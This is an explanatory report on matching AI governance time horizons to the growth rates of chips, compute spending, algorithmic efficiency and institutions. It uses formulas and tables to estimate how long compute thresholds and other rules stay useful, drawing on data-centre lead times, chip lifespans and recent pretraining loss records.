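# Matching governance time horizons to the different speeds of hardware, algorithms and institutions

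## Speeds, delays and the useful life of a rule

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on several things that change at different speeds. Manufacturers bring out new chips, researchers find better ways of using them, firms and public bodies adopt the results, legislatures pass laws, and committees of engineers write the technical standards that make those laws workable. Anyone who writes a rule for AI has to settle, openly or by default, how long it should work before somebody reviews it, replaces it or lets it expire. This period is the rule's governance time horizon.

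A rule's time horizon can be too long or too short. A law intended to last twenty years may rely on a number that is out of date in two, and a rule that officials reopen every six months may never stay the same long enough for firms to build to it.

### The pacing problem

The mismatch is usually called the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the law and oversight meant to govern it. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) make this case at book length in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. As evidence of acceleration, they cite exponential trends such as Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. They argue that legislators write statutes as though circumstances will not change, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have all become slower to react.

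One of their cases shows how this goes wrong. In 1990 the US Congress imposed duties on the states that grew harsher the further a state exceeded the ozone standard then in force. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revisit that standard every five years. The agency changed it in 1997, and the scale of duties, which was tied to the old standard, no longer made sense.

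Marchant's closing chapter, *Addressing the Pacing Problem* (2011), suggests that governments could slow technology down, help law and ethics adapt faster, or do both. Marchant identifies slowing with the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should hold a new technology back until they have adequate assurance that it is safe. Past failures support this idea. A review for the European Union collected fourteen cases, including asbestos and leaded petrol, in which governments and industry failed to heed early signs of harm. But the principle has dozens of formulations, none of which specifies how much evidence of harm should trigger a delay, and a delay holds back a technology's benefits along with its risks. Marchant wants some precaution but thinks that blocking these technologies outright is unlikely to happen and probably misguided. That leaves speeding up the law as the main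 remedy, through some mix of rules that agencies revise as evidence comes in, non-binding measures, and institutional reform. Margan, writing in the actuaries' magazine *Contingencies* in 2025, identified the same two options and judged that controlling the pace of innovation was becoming nearly impossible.

The pacing problem is closely related to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980 in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become slow and costly. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that the pacing problem makes the dilemma worse, because slow institutions use up the early period when intervention is still possible.

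The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) contains the most broadly backed current statement of the mismatch for AI. More than 100 experts helped to prepare it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. According to the report, the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, so the technology can change while the bill is still in progress. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which evidence about risks arrives more slowly than the capabilities that create them. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

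### How developers train a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with a target, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

Developers train AI models on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run. In an invented example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 100 days at 40 per cent of that speed would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. People often confuse FLOP, which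 measures the amount of work done, with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model vast amounts of text and other data, and the model learns to predict what comes next. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Researchers track progress by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

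The result is a general base model, which the developer then refines. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or actions, each receives a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from human judgements or, where one exists, an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. After training, a developer can still get better results by letting the model use more computation on each question to work through intermediate steps before it answers.

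These ingredients advance at different rates. Bengio and colleagues report that most gains came from bigger models and more pretraining until recently, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computing at the time of use. Better methods also raise algorithmic efficiency, which means that a given level of performance needs less training compute. After a threefold gain, it needs a third as much. Developers can save even more compute by training a model on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation, and some researchers have refined highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

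Cheaper training speeds up proliferation, in which more developers become able to build or run a capable model, and to do so on cheaper hardware. Diffusion is the spread of a technology's use among people, firms and public bodies. A model can diffuse to hundreds of millions of users while only a few companies can build one, and a rule for users then serves a very different purpose from a rule for builders.

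### The main kinds of rule

A statute, a law that a legislature passes, carries the most authority and is usually the hardest instrument to change. Statutes tend to state principles and leave the detail to regulators, who write agency rules under powers that the statutes give them. In the United States, an agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. In the European Union (EU), the European Commission can change certain details of a law through a delegated act, a binding measure that needs no new legislative procedure. Courts later apply statutes and rules to particular disputes.

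A numeric threshold is a figure in a statute or agency rule that determines who has which legal duties. A compute threshold, for example, is an amount of training compute above which duties apply. Such thresholds are attractive because developers can know in advance whether a model will exceed them. But the figure usually stands in for something harder to measure, such as danger, and can become a less accurate proxy for it over time.

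Technical standards are documents in which specialists describe how to build, test or manage something. Most are voluntary, but a law can give them force. In the EU, once the Official Journal has cited a harmonised standard, a firm that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

Voluntary commitments are a form of soft law, which includes guidelines, codes of conduct, private standards and other measures that nobody can enforce directly in court. They are quick to write and revise. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 twelve AI companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage risks as their models became more capable, and that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary.

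Such promises vary in how much they are worth. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled 634 soft-law programmes for AI and checked each against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for making sure that the programme delivered, as Marchant reports in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Marchant still favours soft law and points to stem cell research, where the leading journals will not publish scientists who depart from the agreed standards. This gives researchers a strong career reason to comply, even though no court is involved.

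In practice, the instruments are combined. A statute may contain a threshold, leave the detail to an agency and rely on a standards body for the test methods, and each layer has its own timetable.

### Growth rates, lags, lead times and stocks

Talk of technology "outpacing" law runs together four quantities that behave quite differently.

A growth rate is the factor by which something multiplies in a given period. According to figures cited by Bengio and colleagues, the cost of training the most advanced models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Some sources give a doubling time instead. The yearly growth factor is then 2^(12/d), where d is the doubling time in months, so a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year.

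A lag is the delay between an event and the response to it. In 2001 a US appeals court ruled on alleged misconduct by Microsoft from some six years earlier, and the judges remarked on how long that was in the computer industry. A lag measures only elapsed time, so two six-year lags are equal even if the market doubled during one and stood still during the other, though their consequences differ enormously.

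A lead time is the period between a decision and its implementation. When California adopted its zero-emission vehicle mandate in 1990, it set the requirement to start with the 1998 model year to give carmakers time to develop the cars. Unlike a lag, which is rarely chosen, a long lead time can be deliberate and can help the people who must comply.

Another speed is the turnover of installed stock, or how fast new units replace the ones already in use. If a company runs 100,000 chips and replaces the oldest fifth every year, a rule that applies only to newly sold chips will cover 20 per cent of its chips after one year and all of them only after five. Even if the best chip on sale doubles in speed every year, most of the company's chips will still be older models. How much computing anyone can do depends on the installed stock, which sales figures for new chips don't measure.

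To judge whether a law is too slow for a technology, we need to know how much growth the law can absorb before it stops working. People often say only that the technology doubles every year and the law takes two years, which compares a growth rate with a delay and doesn't settle the question.

### Working out how long a number lasts

The useful life of a rule is the time until it no longer sorts cases as its authors intended. For a numeric rule there is a simple formula:

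useful life in years = ln(m) / ln(g)

Here m is the margin, the ratio between the limit and the point where it stops sorting cases, g is the yearly growth factor, and ln is the natural logarithm. After t years, a quantity growing at this rate has grown by a factor of g^t. The margin is gone when g^t = m, and solving for t gives t = ln m / ln g.

Suppose a legislature wants to impose special duties only on exceptionally powerful machines. Ordinary machines score 100 on some scale, so it sets the limit at 1,000, a tenfold margin. Scores double every year, so ordinary machines reach the limit after ln(10)/ln(2), or about 3.3 years, and the rule then covers them too. If the rule takes effect two years after the drafters fix the number, ordinary machines already score 400 by then, the margin has shrunk from tenfold to 2.5-fold, and the rule has about 1.3 years of useful life left.

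The answer depends much more on growth than intuition suggests:

| Margin | Growth of 1.3× a year | Growth of 2× a year | Growth of 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 1.6 years | 0.8 years |
| 10-fold | 8.8 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 100-fold | 17.6 years | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |

With fourfold annual growth, a tenfold margin runs out before a two-year procedure has finished, so the rule is obsolete on the day it takes effect. Raising the margin to a hundredfold only doubles the time before it runs out, and in the meantime the rule may let through many of the cases it was supposed to catch.

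A limit can also fail by missing dangerous systems that fall below it. Suppose lawmakers set a compute threshold at a tenth of what some dangerous ability currently requires. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, developers can reach that ability under the threshold after ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1 years. The same threshold may meanwhile be moving towards covering everyone, and its useful life is the time until the first of these two failures.

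All of this assumes that growth is steady and that the quantity in the rule will keep tracking what lawmakers care about. If developers start getting their gains from computing done when a model is used, a threshold on training compute can become ineffective, however generous its margin. Bengio and colleagues raise this concern.

Rules also tend to stay on the books after their useful life ends. In 1958, when scientists thought carcinogens were rare, the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Research soon suggested that perhaps half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, and that nearly every food contained traces of carcinogens. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts held that only Congress could change the text, which it did in 1996.

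## Chip prices, sales and building times

The formula for a rule's useful life needs a growth rate, and in AI, growth is easiest to measure for hardware. Chips have prices, chipmakers report revenue to investors, and satellites can photograph data centers. Even so, researchers estimated most of the published figures from partial records.

### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI, has estimated what buyers of AI chips got for their money in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For every type of chip, it multiplies the performance of one chip by the number sold and adds up the results. It then divides the total by what buyers paid:

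performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold)

Performance means peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers the chip uses. Without that adjustment, a chip could look twice as fast just by using numbers half as long. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars. Chips that sell in large volumes count for more, so an excellent chip that few people can buy barely affects the result.

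The trend line through these twelve quarters rises by 49 per cent a year, so the performance a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years. The 90 per cent confidence interval is 36 to 66 per cent a year, or a doubling time of 2.3 to 1.4 years.

Actual progress was much less even. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024. Then buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest AI chip maker, and it began roughly doubling every year. Most of the gain comes from switching to newer chips, because each chip's price falls only slightly while it is on sale. Epoch AI puts the price of the H100, Nvidia's main chip before Blackwell, at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, delivers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100.

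A rule tied to chip prices would therefore become outdated in jumps. Over eighteen months, performance per dollar might rise by a tenth or nearly triple, depending on when a new generation of chips arrives. The average also depends on the method used. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 per cent a year instead of about 49. A longer comparison supports the higher figure. The GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, which Nvidia launched in 2016, and that works out to about 49 per cent a year over nine years.

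The inputs are rougher than these percentages suggest. The performance figures come from the makers' specification sheets, which give a theoretical peak. Real performance depends heavily on software, memory and the connections between chips. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the capacity of AI chips to run agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their theoretical computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

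Prices are uncertain too. Epoch AI assigns each chip one representative price, based on reported deals, order values or executives' statements. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturers. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e looks almost six times as good value as an H100, but an outside customer would probably pay more for it than Google does.

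Sales figures are also partly inferred. Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its revenue by chip, so Epoch AI estimates the split, partly from the company's earnings commentary. It estimates that Nvidia sold about 681,000 H100 and closely related H200 chips in total in the last quarter of 2024, with a range of 580,000 to 797,000. Some of these chips will not yet have been installed in a data centre when the quarter ended.

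### More money or better chips

The total computing power of chips sold has grown much faster than their value for money. *Trends in AI*, an Epoch AI dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI says the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, enters the sales figures.

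Training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their day, has grown even faster, about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold.

A developer can increase training compute by spending more or by getting more computation for each dollar. Multiplying the 3.5-fold yearly rise in training costs by the 1.49-fold rise in computation per dollar gives about 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in training compute. Because growth factors multiply, each one's share of the total is its logarithm divided by the total's logarithm. For spending, ln(3.5)/ln(5.2) is 0.76, or roughly three-quarters of the growth.

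That is only a rough check, since the training trend starts in 2020 and the price series in 2023. But the chip sales data give a similar result over a single period. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch AI's price series rose from $3.8 billion to $60 billion, about 16-fold, while performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold. Together they multiplied the computing power sold by about 40, and higher spending again accounts for three-quarters of that growth on a log scale.

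Epoch AI found that in training runs since 2018, chip speed rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips contributed just over a quarter of the resulting growth in compute. Longer training also costs money because it ties up the chips, and developers can't extend it indefinitely. Epoch AI suggests that compute growth could slow after 2027 if training runs stop getting longer, unless developers use more chips instead.

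Individual developers' budgets have grown at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold.

The growth rates imply very different useful lives for rules with the same tenfold margin:

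| Quantity | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of chips sold | 1.49× | 5.8 years |
| Computing power sold per quarter | 2.5× | 2.5 years |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× | 1.9 years |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5× | 1.8 years |
| Frontier training compute | 5× | 1.4 years |

The data-centre figure comes from Epoch AI, which found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. These rates exclude gains in algorithmic efficiency.

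Spending on training compute could slow even if chips keep improving. Chips have improved at a similar average pace for nine years, whereas spending depends on what investors will fund. Epoch AI notes that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and argues that speeding up the build-out from there would require dramatic economic changes. If training budgets stopped growing, better chips alone would raise training compute by about half each year. A compute threshold with a tenfold margin would then last nearly six years instead of less than a year and a half, so lawmakers who choose a threshold are implicitly making an assumption about future investment.

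### Building times and bottlenecks

AI chips run in data centres. The largest now draw around a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million US homes, and typically take 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. Among the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the time from the start of construction to the first gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The one-year figure was a projection by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis.

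Epoch AI dates these milestones using satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It measures building time from when land clearing or construction becomes visible, which leaves out earlier planning and fundraising. If there is no direct sign that a building has started operating, Epoch AI assumes it does so 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't in place. The data cover only large sites in the United States.

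Expansion takes longer further up the supply chain. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long the main steps take, and *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* gives rougher figures for the electricity grid. The table combines them.

| What a company needs | Approximate lead time |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of chips | half a year |
| An ordinary large data centre | 1–2 years |
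| New chipmaking equipment | 1–1.5 years |
| A major upgrade to an existing chip factory | 2 years |
| A very large power plant | 2–3 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |
| A solar, wind or battery project, with permits and grid studies | 5 years |
| A transmission line | 10 years |

The power-plant estimate is optimistic by past standards, since the largest US plants have taken two to six years. Many data-centre developers rely on natural gas plants, which are fairly quick to build, but the backlog for gas turbines stretches into the early 2030s. Data centres are built faster than the grid can expand, which helped push the utility AEP Ohio to pause all new data-centre connections.

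Money doesn't remove these delays quickly. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could have paid for three years of capital spending at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. Yet supplies are still short, and the bottleneck has shifted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) places it in packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, in late 2024 and early 2025, and in high-bandwidth memory later in 2025. Only three companies supply this memory. All were effectively sold out, and the shortage was expected to last through 2027. A rule designed in 2024 around the packaging bottleneck would have targeted the wrong part of the supply chain a year later.

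Epoch AI's lead-time analysis estimates that each tenfold increase in computing investment adds about a year between planning a project and using it. This would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. The predicted slowdown is hard to see so far. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing 2.2-fold a year when the analysis appeared and is now growing threefold. The analysis projected Meta's Hyperion site for late 2029 or 2030, but the November 2026 dashboard shows it reaching the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Companies can shorten lead times when they badly want to, as xAI did when it built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

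Long lead times at least give governments more warning of new computing capacity than anyone gets of a better training method. A gigawatt site is usually visible from space well over a year before it reaches full power, and a new chip factory is visible for longer.

### How long chips stay in use

The claim that AI chips last "three years at the most" is widely repeated. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced it to an anonymous Google engineer quoted in a tweet. The best contrary evidence comes from Titan, a US supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled cages, more than 95 per cent of the GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival ranged from just over 60 per cent to more than 90 per cent, depending on a chip's position. Newer chips draw more power and may fail sooner, but there are signs that they also last longer than three years.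 The head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Fortune (2025) reported that eight-year-old Google chips were running at full utilisation.

A working chip may still not be worth running. Goedecke cites figures according to which a newer B100 uses twice as much power as an A100 but does five times the work, so a company short of electricity might scrap A100s that still work. A chip's economic life, the time it is worth running, is much harder to estimate, and even the largest buyers disagree about it. Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five starting in January 2025, according to a filing quoted by Deep Quarry. Meta lengthened its figure to 5.5 years that same year, according to Hudson Labs. Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, reports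 an analysis by the investment firm Research Affiliates that puts economic life as low as three years. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* also argues that chips may last less time than companies' accounts assume, and includes Nvidia's reply that older chips find buyers on the second-hand market.

For a regulator, a chip's physical life is the safer guide, because a chip that is no longer profitable in a cloud company's data centre can still be used by someone else.

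Suppose every new chip must have a safety feature from a certain date. If the computing power in use grows 2.5-fold a year and nobody retires old chips, chips with the feature will supply 60 per cent of it after one year (1 − 1/2.5), 84 per cent after two and 97 per cent after four. If sales were constant and chips lasted six years, the share would be only two-thirds after four years. Rapid growth therefore brings most computing power under a new rule sooner. But the older chips remain in service, and together they could still support training runs as large as those under way when the rule began.

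### Controls built into chips

Some proposals would have chips count their own computation or stop working without a valid licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware-related mechanisms and rates how close each is to use. Physical inspections and cloud companies' billing records are available now. Software that checks a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers could follow soon, at an estimated cost of under $1 million over several years. Secure on-chip counting still needs research and has no working prototype.

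For on-chip mechanisms, Ansari adopts an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years for development, and that the chips would then take about 4 more years to spread widely enough. Ansari puts the total at six to eight years or more. Four years for the chips to spread is plausible on the arithmetic above if sales keep growing quickly, but too short if they level off. The development estimate is less reliable, because Ansari took it from the literature and did not consult a panel of engineers. Commercial schedules may also lengthen development. Amazon reported in 2026 that customers had already reserved a significant part of its Trainium4 chips, which were still about 18 months from broad availability.

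Ansari thinks governments may have only until sometime between 2032 and 2036 to require such features, because the features depend on a handful of manufacturers dominating advanced chipmaking. A programme that began in 2027 would finish between 2033 and 2035 at the earliest, which is before the optimistic limit of 2036 but after the pessimistic limit of 2032.

At 49 per cent a year, performance per dollar would rise 11-fold in six years and 24-fold in eight, so a computing limit fixed permanently in the circuitry could be badly out of date before most chips had it. Several designs in Ansari's review use licences that expire and need renewal, which would let regulators revise the limit after the chips are sold.

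## Measurements of progress in training methods

Better chips and bigger budgets explain only part of what developers can now train. Gains in algorithmic efficiency also weaken a compute threshold, even if developers buy no more chips. Progress in training methods is harder to measure than progress in chips, because developers usually make several changes at once in a new model and the leading companies keep most of them secret. Some researchers fit statistical trends to many models, and others remove improvements from a model to measure how much each one contributed. Loss figures from two developers' internal records have also been available since November 2026.

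### Trends across many models

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues used data from hundreds of language models to estimate that training methods had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. This works out to roughly 2.5-fold a year, so the compute needed for a given result halved every eight or nine months.

Such estimates are weak because compute and methods improved together, so it is hard to tell how much of a 2023 model's advantage over a 2018 model came from each. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could cut the estimated total gain from methods about tenfold. Over eleven years, that would lower the annual rate only from 2.5-fold to about twofold.

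Two studies from late 2025 used different data. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, looked at what it cost to run models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, from April 2024 to late 2025. For GPQA-Diamond, a test of knowledge and reasoning, they had 138 prices for 93 models. They fitted this equation:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

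β₂ is the rate at which the price falls for models that perform equally well. Among the best-value models, prices fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because chips got cheaper and partly because sellers competed. A separate estimate for open-weight models is meant to remove the effect of competition, because anyone can run these models and sellers therefore can't charge much more than their costs. Dividing that estimate by the fall in hardware prices leaves a fall of about threefold a year.

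That figure describes the cost of running models, which can fall without any change in the cost of training them. It also obscures a wide spread, with prices falling 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The estimate for a software engineering benchmark used just 21 data points, too few to rule out zero progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated training efficiency directly. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so the researchers first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale:

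score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

The next step separates compute from methods:

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

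Models that a developer trained with the same recipe differ mainly in compute, so their scores can be used to estimate k, how much capability rises with extra compute. The capability that compute doesn't account for is b, the quality of the methods. In the study, k averaged 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold, each year.

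This result depends almost entirely on k, which comes from three families of four Meta Llama models each. The first family implies a fivefold yearly gain, the second fourfold and the third twentyfold, and the full uncertainty range is from no gain to 50-fold. The researchers distrust the third family's figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the estimates range from fourfold to eightfold, depending on whether one follows the most capable models or those with the best methods.

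### Removing improvements one at a time

An ablation experiment is a more direct test. Researchers train a model, train it again without one of its improvements, and compare how much compute each version needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues did this for five kinds of component, including the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights at each step). Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. Combined, the improvements they studied gave a 7.9-fold gain over an older design, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Because improvements partly overlap, multiplying published gains together overstates the total.

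None of this comes close to 22,000-fold. Most of the gain that the researchers could reconstruct came from two changes whose benefit grows with scale. The larger was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The researchers trained small versions of both. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives the transformer a 77-fold advantage.

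The other change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Advice from 2020 favoured larger models, but a 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, called for increasing both in equal proportion. Following the older advice wastes little compute in a small training run and much more in a large one.

The researchers reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, an average of about 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

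A yearly rate therefore depends on how fast compute grows as well as on how fast researchers have ideas. If a new method's advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical pace that Gundlach and colleagues use, then the advantage grows about 1.5-fold a year without any new discovery. If compute stops growing, so does the advantage, and a developer with a small fixed compute budget never gets the increase. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Progress can look exponential when researchers compare new models with an LSTM, but much slower when they compare them with an early transformer.

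If investment in AI levelled off, some efficiency gains might stop too, which would make a compute threshold last longer than slower growth in training runs alone implies. The evidence for this is still thin. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, so the results for 2023's models are long extrapolations. The total efficiency gain also leaves out better selection of training data, which might raise efficiency up to threefold.

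The estimates have quite different implications for a threshold with a tenfold margin:

| Evidence | Efficiency gain per year | Time to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation and scaling experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 3.1 years |
| Regression over language models, 2012–2023 | 2.5× | 2.5 years |
| Benchmark prices, 2024–2025 (running costs) | 3× | 2.1 years |
| Common capability scale | 6× (range 1–50×) | 1.3 years (7 months to never) |

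A single company can also progress much faster than any of these averages. In September 2026, the AI company Magic reported matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute (*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, 2026). If efficiency improved threefold a year, that gain would take 3.6 years. However, the comparison is with a published model, and the largest developers may already have equally good undisclosed methods.

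### Loss records from OpenAI and Anthropic

The estimates above come from benchmark results, prices and small experiments, not from the leading companies' internal training records. OpenAI released some of its records on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 and proposes loss as a shared measure on which developers could base safety limits.

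A language model's loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) that actually came next, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. OpenAI measured loss on code from its own internal software that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). This means the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

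Most of the recent fall in pretraining loss came suddenly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. That ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR now gives a range of about four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

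The second line covers only about nine months. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, also collects doubts about the measurements themselves. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. OpenAI also says its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, which the post describes as possible but unlikely.

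Even if the figures are right, they don't isolate the effect of better methods. OpenAI plotted loss against time, and a company can lower its loss over time by improving its training methods or by using more compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help to separate the two.

The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, it produced a model codenamed Spud, which its co-founder Greg Brockman described as two years of research bearing fruit at once. OpenAI also had unused computing capacity that it could draw on once it solved its pretraining problems. gw doesn't claim this is definitely what happened, only that other explanations should have to beat it.

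If gw is right, the steep line reflects a company clearing a backlog, and the curve should flatten again. The whole record would then be a better guide to the long-run pace. It shows a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 in roughly four years, or about 0.06 a year, which is nearly three times the slower slope but well under half the faster one.

Anthropic's data give this reading some support. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, shows the company's own loss curve. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different code, so their levels are not directly comparable, but the shapes of their curves are informative. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before then while OpenAI's had been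 fairly flat. Catching up may therefore explain some of OpenAI's sudden break, but the change at Anthropic suggests that there was another cause as well.

### What loss leaves out

Pretraining loss measures progress in only the first stage of training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The most capable models gain about 16.6 points a year on this index, so the 22-point difference equals about sixteen months of progress that pretraining loss doesn't reflect.

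In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured how common such gains are across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov calculated the loss of their base models and predicted the reasoning models' index scores from loss and release date. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent of the pace at which the best open-weight models improved (95 per cent interval, 35 to 75 per cent). The result barely changed when Ivanov calculated loss on web text instead of code, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's figures depend on its choice of code.

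This finding may not apply to the largest companies' closed models, but in this sample, tracking only loss would have missed about half of the improvement.

Loss can also change without a matching change in capability indices. OpenAI's loss has a break in early 2026 that appears in neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's capability index, according to Techkoll. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use long outputs, such as the intermediate steps of a chain of reasoning. If so, progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat, and slower progress in it could keep an improvement in loss from showing in those scores.

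### When capabilities sped up

The indices have an earlier break. Ho and colleagues found that the most capable models improved by 0.352 units a year on their scale before April 2024 and by 0.689 units afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. Within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more computation to answer each question, so nobody can cleanly separate the effects of these changes.

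The acceleration was not universal either. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, reports that a single straight line best fits the results on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

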